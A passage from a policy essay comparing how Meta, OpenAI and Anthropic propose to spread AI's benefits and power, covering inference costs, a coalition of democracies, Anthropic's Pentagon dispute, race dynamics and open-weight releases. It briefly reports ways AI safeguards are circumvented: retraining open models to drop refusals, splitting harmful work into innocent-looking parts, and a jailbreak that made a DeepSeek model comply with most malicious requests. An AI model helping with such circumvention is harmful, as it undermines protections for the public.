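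Three months later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman suggested that access to AI might eventually be a human right and proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He speculated that 10 gigawatts might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth. He argued for building more compute so that nobody would have to choose between the two.

Building more data centers will reduce the need to choose which work comes first, but won't eliminate it. Altman expects almost everyone to want more AI working for them, so demand will grow along with supply. Under his plan, the company that runs the data centers will usually make that choice.

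More compute is also probably not the main reason prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separated the causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It looked at open-weights models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. Prices still fell threefold each year, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. This effect was larger than that of hardware or of competition between sellers. Extra data centers let a company serve more people, and they help researchers find better algorithms, but buying twice as many chips would not by itself halve the cost of an answer.

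### Why the best model stays expensive

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Their research institute, Epoch AI, estimates that this cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

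The estimate tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, but the best available model's score rises as models improve. A better model usually has more parameters to run and often generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year while the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. On the science test, they associated roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending per answer.

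The table shows how the two trends fit together, assuming the best model now costs $1 a task. It applies Epoch AI's 13-fold fall to the cost of today's level of ability, and Gundlach and colleagues' lowest estimate, a threefold rise, to the cost of the best model.

| Cost of one task | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's best level | $1.00 | $0.08 | $0.006 |
| On the best model of that year | $1.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |

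After two years, the best model would cost about 1,500 times as much as a model that matched today's best. With both on sale, it would still be true that AI was cheaper than ever. The exact ratio is unreliable because the two estimates come from different tests and periods, but the gap would widen under any combination of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20%. It announced no cut for Sol, the strongest of the three, but offered a faster version of it at twice the price. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, described a cycle in which better AI brings more customers, whose money pays for better AI. A company that depends on this cycle has good reason to charge a lot for its best model and much less for its other models.

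Waiting partly solves the problem of high costs at the frontier. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that these costs may not last, because the price of any given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, by its measures, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

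How much it matters to have the newest model depends on what the AI is for. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs the right answer, even if somebody else has a better model. But a tenant in a legal dispute gets less help from last year's model if the landlord is using this year's, however cheap the older one is. Low prices therefore support Altman's promise of prosperity better than his promise about power, because a person's power usually depends on how much others have.

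### Who holds superintelligence before alignment is solved?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems will pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He would then focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

Altman wants AI to be aligned with what people collectively want, whereas Zuckerberg wants each agent to serve its own user. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which satisfies people's short-term wants at the expense of their long-term ones. A landlord's agent aligned in Altman's sense might decline to exploit a tenant's ignorance. But somebody has to find out what people collectively want, and Altman says only that the world should start discussing it soon.

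Solving alignment before distributing superintelligence widely is sensible, because it would be reckless to give a billion people a system that its developer couldn't control. But in practice the developer would hold the system while the work on alignment continued. Altman names no other holder, sets no time limit, and doesn't explain who would decide that the problem was solved. If OpenAI decided, a strict standard could delay distribution for decades, while a lenient one would mean that putting alignment first achieved very little.

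OpenAI would also be using the system during the wait. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They think researchers will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. These systems could also work on the next model, so the public could fall behind, as it did with Larkfield.

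OpenAI releases today's models in stages to give society time to adapt, a method it calls iterative deployment. In "Our principles", Altman traces the method to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing, and he now calls that worry misplaced. Under this method, the public gets new models fairly soon after OpenAI has them. It works as long as models with imperfect alignment are safe enough to release, but *The Gentle Singularity* assumes this won't be true of superintelligence.

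Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when safety falls behind. No such organisation exists yet, but one with the expertise could decide when a system was ready for everyone, so the company that profits from the system would no longer make that decision.

### Trading empowerment for resilience

Access could also narrow again after it had spread, because Altman foresees trading some empowerment for resilience. By resilience he means society's ability to withstand the harm that AI makes possible, such as a new pathogen.

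He would be right if, for example, people began using a model to design viruses. OpenAI should then restrict its help with biology, even though most of the biologists who lost access would be harmless. But a contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *Altman blog on post AGI world* that someone whose assistant refuses to do harm can still use it to build another that won't refuse, or can split the work into innocent-looking parts. The only stable arrangements this critic can see look authoritarian, which is what Altman says he wants to avoid.

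Altman's clause specifies little. Many constitutions let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency, and the better ones specify who may declare the emergency, which rights are exempt and when the powers expire. Altman's clause includes none of these terms. He does promise that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but its users would have no vote on the change and no way to appeal.

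The clause is also in tension with what Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026. According to Wheatley, Altman said that he too worried about AI escaping human control, but that this fear could lead to control by a few, because frightened people want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He wanted people to "deeply control the future". Altman could reply that he objects to large sacrifices of liberty and has allowed for only small ones, but the principles don't limit their size.

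### One provider or many

Suppose a translator in Lima runs her business on one company's AI. Whether that company has rivals makes no difference to her until it doubles its price, closes her account or retrains its model to refuse certain documents. If there are five good providers, she can then switch to another, but if there is only one, she has to accept the new terms or close her business. Her access to AI is the same in both cases, but having five providers gives her much more power.

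The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* objects that Altman's contrast in "Our principles" between a handful of companies and the people leaves out a field of competing providers. It argues that, by Altman's logic, OpenAI could remain at the center and still describe itself as decentralizing power. Altman compares AGI to Tolkien's "ring of power" in a blog post quoted in Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, and proposes sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. But a company that runs the model in its own data centers keeps control of it even when other people can use it.

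Competition among AI companies would not help the translator much if she couldn't switch assistants. Alex Komoroske, a former Google product director, argues in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that a few companies may inevitably own the largest models because the models cost so much. He thinks the greater danger is that the same companies will also store everything their models have recorded about each user. After three years, the translator's assistant has a record of her clients, her prices and the terms each client prefers, which a new assistant would lack. Komoroske wants people to own these records and carry them between services, in a form that nobody else can read.

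OpenAI has rivals, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, so Altman may see no need to ask for more. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 many of the best-value models at low and middle prices had open weights, while closed models had the best scores. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition is one reason prices drop so steeply soon after a new level of ability appears. If they are right, the cheap intelligence Altman wants depends partly on competitors, which he leaves out of his principles.

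Some of OpenAI's other texts go further. Altman and Pachocki want many people, companies, communities and countries to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", and building requires more than a ChatGPT account. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but he rejects the most radical decentralization because it would let any malicious person harm thousands. Ball leads an OpenAI team on how free societies should adapt to AI, but he was giving his own views.

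Ball also raises a problem that more providers would not solve. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to tax, and ordinary people could bargain because they could refuse to fill these roles. If machines fill them instead, a government may no longer need anyone's consent. A superb free assistant would make people better informed and more productive, but it would not restore their bargaining power. Altman's argument assumes that making people more capable gives them more power, and Ball gives a good reason to doubt that.

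### Democratic decisions

Altman's best reply is that, besides wide access, his principle of "democratization" calls for the key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and not by laboratories alone. If OpenAI kept that promise, the number of providers would matter less. American households, for example, have often had only one electricity company to choose from, but public commissions limit what it can charge.

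The concrete steps so far are mostly endorsements of laws. In a policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) supported frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it describes as requiring public reports on catastrophic risks, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted Congress to pass a law that would require a federal agency to test the most capable models and would override state laws on the same risks. These would be real duties imposed by elected legislators, but none of them would give the public a say in what OpenAI trains, whose values it trains in, or who gets the best model first.

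The Decoder also says it is unclear how the promise fits with the millions of dollars that AI laboratories spend on politics through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise unlimited money. A company that helps elect the legislators who will regulate it takes part in a democratic process, but with far more influence than an individual voter.

### Sharing the gains

In its 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI admits that the gains from AI could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI" even as more people use it (quoted in The Decoder). Its main remedy is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also reports a proposal for safety nets that would expand automatically. Outlook Business'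 *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* reports proposals for a "Right to AI" and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

The fund would address a weakness in the argument from price. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that if machines produce most of the value, most of the wealth will go to whoever owns them, and cheap access doesn't make anyone an owner. But the fund would have to be enormous, since even $1 trillion paying out 4% a year would give each of about 340 million Americans less than $120 annually. The paper proposes no size for the fund and no tax rate. It also focuses on the United States, so the translator in Lima could help make OpenAI rich without receiving a dividend.

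OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas exploratory and invites others to improve them. The company promised research grants, fellowships and discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and more than 400 people and organisations responded. In August it chose 14 projects and gave them a total of $1 million in cash (about $71,000 each on average) and up to another $1 million in credit for using its models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

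The grants pay for useful research. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy in which labour earns less, and the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways to spread assets. The projects run for six months and report in 2027. But a company that wanted to keep all its profits could easily afford $1 million for research on how to share them. A binding promise to share profits, like the Windfall Clause, would be much better evidence that OpenAI intends to do so, and neither the paper nor the grants include one.

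## Anthropic's case for a coalition of democracies

Zuckerberg and Altman write mostly about individual users, while Amodei writes mostly about countries. He thinks the countries that lead in AI will set the terms for everyone else, so he wants a coalition of democracies to lead.

### From an entente to a coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called this an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Eventually,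 even the worst adversaries might give up competing in return for the benefits. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei's tone was darker in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He said he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons. He also raised the possibility that autocracy might become unacceptable once powerful AI exists.

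Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two scenarios for competition with China. In one, the US tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the US leaves loopholes open and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. A month later, Amodei listed terms for the coalition and said he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

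### Power, repression and chips

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each on military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

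The comparison may overstate the importance of the model, since a country can't use even an excellent drone design unless it can build the drones. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services.

Amodei also fears that AI could make repression permanent. He argues, much as Ball does, that rulers would no longer need soldiers and police who might refuse orders. A powerful AI system could also read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that a balance of power between countries would not solve this. Several dictatorships with powerful AI could be unable to conquer one another and still repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

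These two fears explain why Amodei wants democracies to lead, and he thinks chips are how they can do it. According to Anthropic, China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but it can't make enough advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through companies in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites "one study" estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its restrictions.

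Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose a lead of 12 to 24 months, but rough arithmetic gives a similar range. If America has 11 times China's compute and each country's compute doubles every six months, China would need about 21 months to reach the amount America has now. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and Chinese developers had those algorithms too, they would match today's American models in just under a year. If compute doubled only once a year and algorithms did not improve, they would need almost three and a half years.

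The lead is much shorter so far. In May, Anthropic put it at several months or more and blamed two kinds of evasion. Chinese developers got American chips through smugglers, including $2.5 billion of servers in one federal case. They also rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because US law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The second kind of evasion was distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

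Anthropic may be right that closing these loopholes would lengthen the lead. But a short lead despite a large advantage in chips could also mean that compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic replies that the advantage compounds, because researchers need compute to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. Stricter enforcement would help settle the matter. If Chinese developers lost most of their access to American chips and still kept up, the case for the coalition would be much weaker.

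Amodei has argued for chip controls even when they hurt a business partner. In January 2026, as the US moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in his company. But the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a company that cared only about profit might support them too.

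### The terms of membership

Amodei proposes six areas of cooperation:

- **Supply chain.** Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- **Safety.** Members coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence agencies track people who try to misuse AI.
- **Benefits.** Members use trade and regulation to spread AI's gains faster, for example by aligning how they approve new medicines.
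- **Defence.** Members protect one another with AI and make sure that they collectively produce enough drones, cyberdefences and classified compute.
- **Repression.** Members reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.
- **Jobs.** Members coordinate economic support, because an unemployment crisis in one country can spread to others.

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, followed by countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

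He says much less about how the coalition would govern itself. He proposes no voting rule, no procedure for admitting or expelling members, and no body to decide whether a country has met the standards. NATO and the European Union spent years negotiating such rules, and an essay can't be expected to contain them all. But somebody will have to hold the power to admit members, which is one of the most important in the plan.

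### What members would get

The table applies the five things that can be shared to Amodei's plan.

| What can be shared | Inside the coalition | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Wide, with help to adopt AI quickly | Whatever members agree to sell |
| Weights | Developers keep them secure | The same |
| Compute | Free trade in chips and chipmaking equipment | Adversaries are cut off |
| Decisions | Governments coordinate safety rules; developers choose what to train | No say |
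| Gains | Members cooperate to spread them | Some help for developing countries |

Amodei's plan goes further than Altman's on compute. A member country that could buy any chip it wanted could train its own models, which a ChatGPT subscription doesn't allow. But doing so would take billions of dollars and a lot of expertise, so most members would probably buy AI from the countries that already lead.

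Anthropic appears to expect control of frontier AI to be concentrated. In its preferred scenario for 2028, a small number of developers, all of them American, lead at the frontier, and American AI is "the backbone of the global economy". If the coalition succeeded completely, a few companies and one government would therefore control frontier AI, even though people in dozens of countries used it.

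The coalition's success would also weaken the bargaining position of countries outside it. In Anthropic's worse scenario, the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centers across much of the world. This gives Beijing influence over the buyers, but it also means that Peru could go to Huawei if the coalition offered it unfair terms. In the better scenario, Chinese firms compete for customers only in a few autocracies, so Peru would have to accept the coalition's terms or do without.

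### Democracies and AI companies as threats

Amodei doesn't assume that democratic governments can be trusted with this power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth. He worries about democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a handful of officials with an army of drones might be able to seize power.

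He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would permit autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, with great caution. By June, he had added that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for such weapons, and that governments should ban their use at home. The law allows agencies to buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wanted to stop this too.

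Amodei's most original proposal is a right to equal AI. If a tax authority used AI to go through ten years of a café owner's records and then demanded $40,000, she would have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the authority may use in her case. He suggests that lawmakers or courts could base this right on due process or the right to a lawyer.

Zuckerberg would give the café owner a free AI agent, which might be far weaker than the authority's. Amodei would require her AI to match the authority's, so she would keep up as models improved. The authority could also meet that requirement by using a weaker model itself.

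However, the right applies only against governments, so it would not help the tenant. It also can't protect people from surveillance they never hear about. And a court could enforce it only if the government disclosed which AI it had used, and agencies would resist disclosing this in national security cases.

Amodei suggests checking AI companies through regulation, more separation of power, and public promises not to take steps such as stockpiling military hardware or using their products for propaganda. One example he gives of a check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

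### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

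Amodei thinks the law permits too much, so a promise to obey it would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. In January he wrote that the government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal bases. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).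 Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further challenge.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that it means what it says about limits on democracies. A company that only wanted to sell AI to the American military would have accepted them. The contract was small for a company worth around $1 trillion, but the designation also affects its sales to contractors. Anthropic also fell out with the government whose leadership in AI it most wants to secure. Some critics had accused it of being too close to that government. In January, The Decoder reported complaints about the contract and about Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

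The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend them. Anthropic wrote in May that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules that govern AI. The company can reply that any supplier may refuse a sale, and that it never tried to stop the military from buying a different model. But the Pentagon can turn to a developer with fewer objections, so one company's refusal is a weak protection, and if Amodei's two limits matter, Congress needs to write them into law.

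### Who counts as a democracy, and who is in charge?

The dispute is awkward for the proposed coalition because the United States would lead it. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, but Anthropic could not get the American government to accept two such safeguards in a contract.

Amodei is probably right to judge countries by what they do with AI and not only by whether they hold elections, since many elected governments spy on journalists. But someone has to decide whether a country meets that standard and be able to enforce the decision. If a small member of the coalition used AI to track the opposition, the others could stop selling it chips. They couldn't do the same to the United States, which designs most of the chips and is home to the leading developers. Amodei writes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

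In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others, but he agrees with Amodei about denying chips to China. Someone can consistently distrust American power and still think that Chinese leadership would be worse.

America's allies would have some influence in the coalition. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, so the US can't build its data centers without them. But only the few rich members with essential factories would have this influence, and most countries would depend on their goodwill.

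### Would a lead cause a race or a war?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, attacked the entente soon after Amodei proposed it. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) calls it a "suicide race". Tegmark argues that developers will probably build human-level AI before they know how to control it, so both sides will lose once either one succeeds, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He adds that if the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Tegmark would prefer every country to develop "tool AI", which people can control, and to hold back anything more general until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as nuclear engineers must.

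Like Aguirre's objection to Meta's plan, this objection applies no matter who builds the system. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks a lead would help. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He admitted that this might be futile. It would be difficult with a lead of only several months, because a six-month delay would use up most of it.

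Anthropic adds that a close race would pressure everyone to release models too early. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. In a US government evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer American developers to Chinese ones, but they don't show that either group could control superintelligence.

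Tegmark's own plan also involves concentrated power. Once America and China had both adopted safety standards, he would have them jointly force the rest of the world to do the same. That may be necessary to stop a dangerous technology, but two governments would be deciding for everyone.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, raise a different objection, which doesn't depend on alignment being hard. A race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. But in that case a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to sabotage or bomb the data centers before the superintelligence was finished. The rival might attack unless its spies could steal the weights, in which case it would keep up and the lead would disappear.

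Amodei gives rivals some grounds for this fear. In January he doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He meant this as a reason for democracies not to fall behind, but a Chinese general could conclude the same about China. The coalition's best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

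Anthropic could reply that it doesn't want the race Katzke and Futerman describe. It denies that the competition has a finish line, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But the Marines in Amodei's analogy would easily defeat the swordsmen, and Anthropic wants a lead of up to two years that keeps growing. China would have trouble telling a defensive lead of that size from preparation for conquest.

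A longer lead therefore leaves more time for safety but gives rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think both sides would do better to hold back. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the government should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

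The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman assume that a country gains very little by racing alone. They give that outcome only 2 points because they expect the winner to risk war, lose control of its AI, or hand so much power to a few officials that its own democracy collapses.

| Value of racing alone | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
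| 5 | More than 17% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | No level of confidence is enough |

Amodei would presumably choose a number near the bottom of the table, because he thinks a democratic lead could end very well. Better safety research and stronger limits on governments would make winning less dangerous, but that would also make racing more tempting.

A country can also become more confident in its rival by inspecting it. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. That seems less true now that the strongest models are commercial products, since inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training in the same buildings. They could still count chips, which come from a small number of factories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also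 uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the US is far ahead. A large lead would give the US more to offer and more to threaten with. But it would also give the US less reason to accept limits, and China might not sign an agreement that made its disadvantage permanent. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable.

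### Risks that don't stop at the border

A pathogen designed with AI would infect people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that the coalition is therefore too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the members distrust, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak health systems and cyberdefences. He wants the United Nations to start work on verification and a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

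Amodei's best answer is that broad agreements are slow and often fail. Ryan himself recalls that negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the US rejected the draft in 2001. If powerful AI is a year or two away, a few like-minded governments could agree on common tests long before the General Assembly could. The coalition also doesn't rule out a wider treaty. Amodei sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, since even dictators don't want terrorists to start a pandemic.

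Ryan's preferred model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes rivals as well as friends. It is a mixed precedent for sharing power, because it recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states and requires the others to forgo such weapons. Like Amodei's coalition, it concentrates possession while sharing peaceful benefits. But the treaty also commits the five to pursue disarmament in good faith, which they have done poorly, while Amodei asks for no similar commitment from the countries that would lead in AI.

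## Which models have been released with open weights

Of the five things that can be shared, weights are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a developer has posted them. By December 2026, Meta had posted the weights of some models but not of its best ones. OpenAI had posted the weights of two general-purpose models in 2025, but by December 2026 these were far behind its newest models. Anthropic had posted none. The most capable open-weight models came from Chinese companies.

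### What a release hands over

If the translator in Lima stops paying for an AI service and downloads a model's weights instead, she can keep running her copy whatever the developer does. She can also retrain it, perhaps on her old translations, to use the terms her clients prefer.

Retraining can also undo the developer's choices. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model R1 to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Other people retrain open models to stop them from refusing dangerous requests. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei says it is very difficult to put guardrails on open models or monitor how people use them.

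The translator doesn't usually get the training data, so she can't rebuild the model or check what it learned from. Open weights also differ from open source software in an important way, because nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads source code to find mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that people who call open models safer are mostly borrowing an argument that applies to software. He is right that people can't inspect weights by reading them, but outsiders can still test a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights.

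A user who downloads a model's weights doesn't automatically get the next model, because only the developer decides whether to release it. The user's copy will work as well in five years as it does today, but competitors may be using something much better by then. The user also has to find a computer that can run the model.

### How much memory a model needs

Developers often train a model with 16 bits for each weight, or parameter, and then compress it to about four, usually with a small loss of quality. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 117 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion needs about 500. A common type of data center chip has 80 gigabytes, so the smaller model fits on one chip and the larger needs at least seven.

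| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits | Fewest 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | 1 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

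Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they can hold the model at eight bits per parameter, which takes 816 gigabytes.

Speed is also a limit. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each one. At eight bits per parameter, the computer must read 42 gigabytes per token. A Mac Studio reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so two working in turn can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 averaged 43,000 tokens per task in the tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). At that speed, such a task would take the two Macs about 25 minutes.

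This might suit a translator who can leave the machines running over lunch, but not a company with thousands of customers. A data center can also read the weights once to serve several customers' requests at the same time, which makes each answer cheaper. Most people who use a large open model will therefore rent it from a company that hosts it, even though they could download it.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

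After the LLaMA leak of 2023, Meta made open releases its policy. It allowed most businesses to use Llama 2 for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models then available. Zuckerberg argued at the time that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies and help people deploy AI more evenly and safely.

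He also had a commercial reason for releasing Llama. Nolan quotes him as saying that it didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. He had already said on a podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make a release unsafe, so his caution in July 2025 was less of a reversal than it seemed.

After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta released no general-purpose successor with open weights for 16 months. Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, was proprietary when it came out in April 2026. Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

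The first was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August 2026, the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell it, with very few conditions. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this an improvement on the old Llama licences. Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, so individuals have more practical control over it than over a much larger model, but it is also much less capable.

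On the same day, Meta promised to release a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", Fox Business reported in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta released the weights of that version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October.

By then Meta had newer models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, limiting the strongest version to partners, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A few days before the open release, it had also announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

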